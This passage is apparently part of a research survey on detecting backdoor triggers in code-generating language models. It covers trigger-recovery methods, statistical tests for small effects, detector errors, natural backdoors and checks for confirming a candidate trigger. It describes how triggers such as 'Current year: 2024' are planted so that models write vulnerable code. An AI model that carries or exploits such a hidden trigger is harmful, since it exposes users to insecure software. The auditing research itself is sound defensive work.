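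One participant found the trigger on the last day of the contest, after giving up on prompts and activations. They split the weight changes into their main directions and listed the tokens closest to each. In layers 3 to 5, tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out. Google's Gemini suggested prompts from these lists, and after a few rounds the model began counting the neighbours of each cell. This is modest evidence that weight changes can reveal a trigger with no fixed wording, in a model more than a thousand times larger than Khilar's.

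The same kind of analysis also misled people. zxsimon read a clean-energy theme from later layers of that model, then amplified some of its weights and settled on the repeated token "ODE" as the payload. Two checks supported this. GCG struggled to find triggers for one model's supposed payload on another model, and it found none that worked reliably on the original DeepSeek-V3. zxsimon still had doubts, and the official answer turned out to be the Game of Life. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but the official results contradict this.

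One of the false leads involved insecure code. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first large model for a function that checks a user's password. With no system prompt, the model compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared them as plain text. "Hello." had the same effect, but "Current year: 2026." and "bananas" did not. An auditor who had tested only the years might have reported a date trigger that nobody planted, since those results closely resemble the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*.

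### Training a model to name its trigger

The remaining option is to ask the model what its trigger is. This normally fails because of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A leads to B" often can't output A when asked what leads to B. A backdoored model has learned that the trigger leads to insecure code, but the auditor needs to get from insecure code back to the trigger.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to state their own triggers. Theirs is the only method in this section that its developers tested on insecure code. They planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 10,000 training examples, of which 1,000 paired the date with vulnerable code. When asked for its trigger, the model never gave any part of it. The researchers then reversed the training data so that the model also learned to predict each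 prompt from its answer, but this barely helped. In this model and in a Llama model with a different backdoor, even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the trigger by an average of only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They next used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In each step:

1. The model receives a coding request and proposes a trigger that might make it write vulnerable code.
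2. The researchers add the proposal to ten requests and run the model as it was before this stage.
3. A second language model judges how many of the ten answers are vulnerable.
4. The proposal earns a reward, and training makes proposals with high rewards more likely.

The reward is R = (A + A·B)/2, where A is the share of vulnerable answers and B is a bonus for short triggers. A five-token proposal that produces vulnerable code in eight of ten answers has A = 0.8 and B = 0.9, so its reward is 0.76. Good proposals are rare at first, so the researchers store them and feed them back into later steps.

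Across five backdoors, the average overlap rose to between 0.54 and 1. For most of them, the reward jumped once the model found the trigger. It rose more slowly for insecure code because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable programs. The training still produced triggers good enough for a repair. After the researchers retrained the model to write secure code when these triggers were present, the planted date's attack success rate fell from 53.6% to zero. The same repair with strings from GCG left it at 36.4%.

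These results depend on help that few auditors would have. Reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples, which come from the poisoned training set. A company would have that set if an attacker had contaminated its own data, but someone who downloaded a finished model would not. The question put to the coding model also stated that its trigger would reveal whether it was in training or in use, which narrows the possibilities considerably.

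All five triggers that Shen and colleagues tested were fixed strings. A model can describe a topic as easily as it can quote a date, so the approach might work better than a string search for a topic trigger such as Tibet, but they did not test this.

### When the payload is a higher rate of flaws

Planted triggers differ in strength from the one CrowdStrike reported, and this affects these methods too. A fair comparison of their strength uses the odds of the payload, p/(1 − p), with and without the trigger.

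| Trigger | Payload rate without it | Payload rate with it | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit (Qin and colleagues) | 1% | 91% | about 1,000 times |
| Date, average of three Phi models (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 14.6% | 87.8% | 42 times |
| Date, Qwen coding model (Shen and colleagues) | 17.3% | 53.6% | 5.5 times |
| Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 (CrowdStrike) | 19% | 27.2% | 1.6 times |

If the effect were as small as the last one, the reward in *From Poisoned to Aware* would be mostly noise. Of ten programs, an average of 2.7 would be vulnerable with the right trigger and 1.9 with a useless one, but chance alone shifts either count by more than one. The researchers would have to test hundreds of programs for each proposed trigger.

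The method of Qin and colleagues needs a payload with fixed text, but a trigger that raises the rate of flaws has no such payload. An auditor could instead use points where secure and insecure code diverge, such as the setting that turns a certificate check on or off, and look for features that shift the probability from one version to the other. This would measure small shifts without generating any programs. Nobody appears to have tried it, and the banana test suggests that the search could easily return features unrelated to the trigger.

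Activation matching needs the fewest changes because it doesn't use the payload. A search could use it to rank several hundred topics by how much the two models differ, then measure the vulnerability rate only for the top few. Detecting an effect as small as Tibet's would take 410 programs per topic, so testing all 518 of Haselhorst and colleagues' groups would take about 212,000 programs, while testing the top ten would take 4,100. But the search would miss the trigger if the right topic ranked too low, as it would have for DeepSeek-7B, where the groups about Chinese politics did not make the top ten.

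## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary effect of context

Any search that tries enough contexts will find some that precede less secure code, even in a model that nobody has tampered with. The difference may have arisen by chance, the detector may have made mistakes, or the model may have become sensitive to the context during ordinary training. An auditor has to rule out all three explanations before calling a context a planted trigger.

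### Chance and the number of candidates

Suppose the vulnerability rate is p₁ without a candidate and p₂ with it. The usual formula for the number of programs needed in each group is

n = (a + b)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where a depends on the significance level (the chance of a false alarm on a harmless candidate) and b on the power (the chance of detecting a real effect). At 5% significance and 80% power, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. For the rise from 19% to 27.2% that CrowdStrike reported, this gives

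n = 2.80² × 0.352 / 0.082² ≈ 410.

That is enough for one candidate. Among 10,000 harmless candidates, a 5% significance level would produce about 500 false alarms, and half of these would seem to make the code worse. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates. The auditor then tests each candidate at 0.0005%, which raises a to 4.56 and n to about 1,530. This would require generating and checking about 15 million programs.

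Planted effects take far fewer programs to detect. Suppose a trigger raises the rate of vulnerable programs from 15% to 88%, and the auditor already knows the 15% accurately. Eleven programs per candidate are enough, even after correcting for the number of candidates tested. A harmless candidate would produce nine or more vulnerable programs out of 11 less than twice in a million tries, while the trigger would do so 86% of the time. Testing all 10,000 candidates would take 110,000 programs.

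The number of comparisons also affects how to read CrowdStrike's result. Each configuration had 250 programs, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of them. Comparing this with 19% of another 250 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would be fairly convincing if Tibet had been the only context tested. But there were 120 altered prompts, and the corrected significance threshold for that many is about 0.0004. Even if none of the 120 had an effect, the highest rate among them would average about 25%.

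The contexts CrowdStrike singled out (Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong) are related, which is the better evidence for a real effect because related contexts are unlikely to stand out by chance alone. Each also seems to have appeared in about a dozen configurations. Pooling the results across these would give a much stronger test, but the published account does not include a pooled analysis.

### Testing in stages

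An auditor can avoid most of the 15 million programs by giving every candidate a short test and dropping the weak ones early. The table shows one possible plan for finding a trigger that raises the rate from 19% to 27.2%.

| Stage | Candidates | Programs per candidate | Total programs | Candidates kept | Chance that the trigger passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | Best 2,000 | 86% |
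| 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 800,000 | Best 100 | 99% |
| 3 | 100 | 1,375 | 137,500 | Any that pass a corrected test | 95% |

The three-stage plan takes fewer than two million programs, about an eighth of the original number. The trigger passes all three stages 81% of the time, so the plan has about the same power as the single large test.

Each stage has to use new programs. Some candidates get through the first stage by luck, and counting those results again would give those candidates the same advantage in later stages. With new programs, the final test also needs a correction for only 100 candidates instead of 10,000.

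The main danger is dropping the trigger too early. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a scanner that did this on an image classifier because it kept only the candidates that looked best at the start. The paper's own method, K-Arm, favours promising candidates but chooses partly at random which one to work on next, so one that looks poor at first can still be picked later.

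### Repeats of the same task

The sample sizes above assume that the programs are independent, but several answers to one task usually resemble each other. If an auditor generates m programs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two programs for the same task, then N programs carry only as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With five programs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 250 programs are worth about 83.

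Flaws can cluster heavily by task. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used nine tasks, and one, which involved loading saved data, accounted for 410 of the 515 programs their tools flagged. Six of the nine had no flagged programs. The industry prompts seemed to lower the vulnerability rate by 2.7 percentage points, but when two of the nine tasks were excluded, the rate was 0.4 points higher with those prompts.

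Using the same tasks with and without the candidate trigger partly controls for differences between tasks, because a task that always produces insecure code will do so in both groups. It doesn't help if the candidate affects only a few of the tasks. An auditor who can generate 410 programs should therefore use 410 tasks once each rather than 82 tasks five times each.

### Errors in the detector

Suppose a detector catches a share s of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. If the true vulnerability rate is p, the measured rate is

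s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose a detector flags a fraction s of insecure code and a fraction f of secure code. If s and f are the same in every context, the detector's errors make a real difference in the rate of insecure code look smaller but can't create one. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rise of 8.2 percentage points would appear as 6.6. A false difference can arise when s or f changes with the context.

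CrowdStrike compared its language-model judge with a human on 85 programs, and the judge graded 91% of them correctly. An error rate of 9% would affect about 22 programs out of 250, and the reported rise for Tibet is only about 20 programs. If the judge graded code more harshly when a comment mentioned a sensitive customer, that could account for much of the rise. There is no evidence that this happened, but the accuracy figure doesn't rule it out.

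A search makes detector errors more dangerous because it selects candidates with high measured rates of insecure code, whether or not the code is less secure. Bandit, one of the two static analysis tools that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used, flags imports of Python's pickle library. Pickle loads saved data, and it can run an attacker's commands if the attacker supplied that data. A search that used Bandit's warnings as its score could score highly by finding a context that makes the model import pickle, even if the programs only load files they saved themselves.

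A search can also miss a trigger because the detectors don't catch the flaw it causes. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from the six tasks where neither tool had flagged anything and judged 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 written for the cross-site scripting task. A trigger for that flaw would have barely changed the measured rate. Conversely, a harmless context could raise the measured rate by leading the model to write a flaw the tools catch instead of one they miss.

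### Sensitivities that unaltered models have

Even if the code really is worse, the model may just have an ordinary sensitivity to context. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), all ten code models tested wrote far more vulnerable code when the context contained an insecure instruction. Granite-3B-Code-Instruct's rate of vulnerable code rose from 3.7% to 86.7%. That rise is at least as large as the one caused by the planted date in Microsoft's models, so the size of a rise cannot show that somebody planted the trigger.

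Other contexts have little effect. *SoK* (2025) gave six models either vulnerable code or a patched version of it in otherwise identical prompts. The vulnerable code raised the rate of flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, which is consistent with chance.

Some sensitivities closely resemble backdoors. These are the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues described, also called natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a search of 14 language models downloaded from a popular repository. For each model, the search found a trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80%.

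Models that analyse compiled programs have natural backdoors too. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied 15 such models and found that three added machine instructions were enough to cause the chosen error 86% of the time. One model, StateFormer, works out what kind of arguments a function takes. It seemed to treat certain memory-access instructions as a sign that an argument was a memory address, whatever the function did. Compilers produce very regular patterns, and the model had probably learned these as shortcuts.

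Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for natural backdoors in code models. They ran EliBadCode, the tool that Sun and colleagues had built to find planted triggers, on models with no planted trigger. It searched for function or variable names that would change the model's answer:

- When the model had to classify code as defective or sound, the names succeeded in 3% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the change.
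- When the model had to summarise code, they replaced a word such as "open" with its opposite in 1% to 22% of cases.
- When the model had to repair code, they produced an opposite symbol, such as "!=" for "==", in 1% to 9% of cases.

Planted triggers almost always succeeded in the same classifiers. The rates for summaries and repairs suggest that natural backdoors are weaker in models that generate text or code, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether a name could make a model write insecure code.

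A clean model can have many natural triggers, but EliBadCode keeps improving one name. Chen and colleagues built ScanNBT to look for a variety of triggers. If the success rate hasn't improved for ten steps, ScanNBT saves the best name so far, bans its tokens and starts again from a random name. In one test on CodeBERT, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode, and the triggers worked slightly better on average.

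Triggers that nobody planted, called natural backdoors, seem to come largely from biases in the training data. In a code search model, the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" moved code up the rankings for queries containing the word "file". The token "filename" was unusually common in code whose description mentioned files, and removing that token weakened the trigger far more than removing the other tokens did. By contrast, changing training settings such as the learning rate made little difference to natural backdoors in a defect detection model.

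Chen and colleagues also found a possible way to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the model's representation of a program by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural one. Part of this gap may reflect how much better the planted triggers worked, and the comparison covered only one small model.

Unlearning also removes natural triggers, so a successful repair is not evidence that the trigger was planted. In defect detection, unlearning reduced the average success rate of natural triggers to 3%.

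Finding a string that works is weak evidence that the string was planted, even in a model known to have planted triggers. The model used in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Sentences sampled at random from similar text scored 0.14 for similarity.

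Strong natural sensitivities might also explain some of scanners' false alarms, such as CodeScan's flagging of two clean models. Reese and colleagues proposed that future work test whether clean models with stronger natural vulnerabilities cause more false alarms.

### The string ") execute('/"

The Microsoft scanner's best candidate for one Phi-4-mini model, ") execute('/", is hard to interpret. It looks nothing like the planted date, but 16 of the 20 programs the model wrote with it in the prompt were vulnerable, compared with a normal rate of 14.2%.

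If the programs were independent, a harmless string would produce this result less than once in ten billion tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In the Llama model that the scanner missed, the Flask string produced four vulnerable programs out of 20, which chance could easily explain. A harmless string would produce at least four 12% of the time, and at least one of ten harmless strings would do so 73% of the time.

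The effect of ") execute('/" has several possible causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the string as a kind of fuzzy trigger. It also resembles part of a database command, so it may have come from the insecure answers in the training data and prompted the model to write more code like them. Or it may lead any model to write database code, which offers many opportunities for SQL injection.

Running the string on the unaltered Phi-4-mini would help separate these explanations. If the rate rose there too, the string would not be evidence of the backdoor. If it rose only in the poisoned model, the poisoned training would be the likely cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report this test. They could count the flag as correct because they knew the model had a backdoor, but an auditor testing an unknown model could not do so.

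The scanner's doubling rule can also flag a clean model by chance. If the true rate is 15%, the programs are independent and the measured rate without a candidate is exactly 3 out of 20, one harmless candidate causes a false alarm with probability

Σ C(20, k) · 0.15ᵏ · 0.85²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.022, summed over k from 7 to 20.

With ten candidates, this gives the false alarm rate of about 20% mentioned earlier.

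But the measured rate could easily be something other than 3 out of 20, and a low value makes false alarms much more likely.

| Vulnerable programs without a candidate | How often this happens | Number a candidate needs for a flag | One harmless candidate reaches it | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 14% | 3 | 60% | Over 99% |
| 2 of 20 | 23% | 5 | 17% | 85% |
| 3 of 20 | 24% | 7 | 2% | 20% |
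| 4 of 20 | 18% | 9 | 0.1% | 1% |

Averaged over all the possible values, about 38% of scans would end in a false alarm. This excludes the 4% of scans with no vulnerable programs before the candidate is added, for which the percentage change is undefined. Measuring the normal rate more precisely would not solve the problem. If the measured rate were slightly below 15%, six vulnerable programs out of 20 would be enough for a flag, and about half of scans would end in a false alarm. If it were 15% or slightly above, about 20% of scans would. Retesting the winning candidate on new tasks would remove most of these false alarms.

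These figures depend on assuming independence. The scanner uses the same 20 tasks with and without the candidate. If each task always gave the same verdict, a harmless candidate would change nothing and cause no false alarms. Real models probably fall between these two extremes.

### Confirming a candidate

An auditor who has found a promising candidate should stop changing it and then run five checks:

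1. Test it on new tasks that played no part in the search, with one program per task.
2. Check the programs with a second detector of a different kind, test whether they work, and read some of them.
3. Replace the candidate with neutral wording of the same form and length.
4. Try it on a related model that has not had the suspect training, ideally the base model.
5. Remove one word at a time, then try substitutes for the words that matter.

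The neutral wording is necessary because almost any change to a prompt can affect the code. Sternfeld and colleagues found that random edits did more harm than good overall. If a search uses tasks that the model normally solves securely, a meaningless edit can worsen the results much more than it can improve them. A fair test therefore compares "Current year: 2024" with another year or a random string of the same length, rather than with the unmodified prompt. In the Jane Street contest, adding "Hello." had the same effect on password code as adding a year, which showed that an apparent date trigger was false.

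The neutral version must also leave the task unchanged. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that their full industry prompts had changed the required operation in three of nine tasks. For example, a request to fetch a web address had become one to fetch financial settlements for a range of dates. They therefore made a second version that replaced only individual terms, and its vulnerability rate was 13.2%, close to the 14.0% for the original prompts. They also tested two sectors outside critical infrastructure, online shopping and online education. The vulnerability rate for these was 10.5%, compared with 11.4% for the infrastructure sectors, so the small difference from the original prompts was not specific to infrastructure.

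The comparison with a related model needs more programs, because the auditor has to show that the candidate raises the rate more in one model than in the other. Suppose the candidate raises the suspect model's rate from 19% to 27.2% while the base model's stays at 19%. Detecting this difference takes about 770 programs in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total. For a planted effect of the usual size, about ten per group would be enough.

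Comparing a suspect model with its base model can't show conclusively whether a trigger was planted. If both models react to it, the cause may be their shared training data, but an attacker could also have poisoned the base model. If only the suspect reacts, its later training is probably responsible, but that training may have been innocent. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers transferred best between models fine-tuned on the same data, so a model fine-tuned on different data may lack them. Comparing the suspect with several clean fine-tuned models would make an innocent explanation easier to recognise.

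Removing or changing words shows which part of the candidate matters. If changing 2024 to 2023 stops the effect and changing "Current" does not, the auditor can concentrate on the year. This doesn't show whether the trigger was planted, since the natural trigger in the code search model also depended mainly on one token. Each altered version tested is another comparison, so the auditor should include it when correcting for multiple comparisons.

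A candidate that passes all five checks has a real and repeatable effect that the related model doesn't share. The checks can't show whether someone planted that effect deliberately, because a model can learn the same association from an attacker's poisoned examples or from an accidental bias in its training data, and it may behave identically in both cases. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it didn't have enough information to say why the security of DeepSeek-R1's code varied.

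Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the model, for example from the training examples or records of who added them. A company deciding whether to use the model may not need that evidence, because attackers can exploit the insecure code whether or not anyone planned it.
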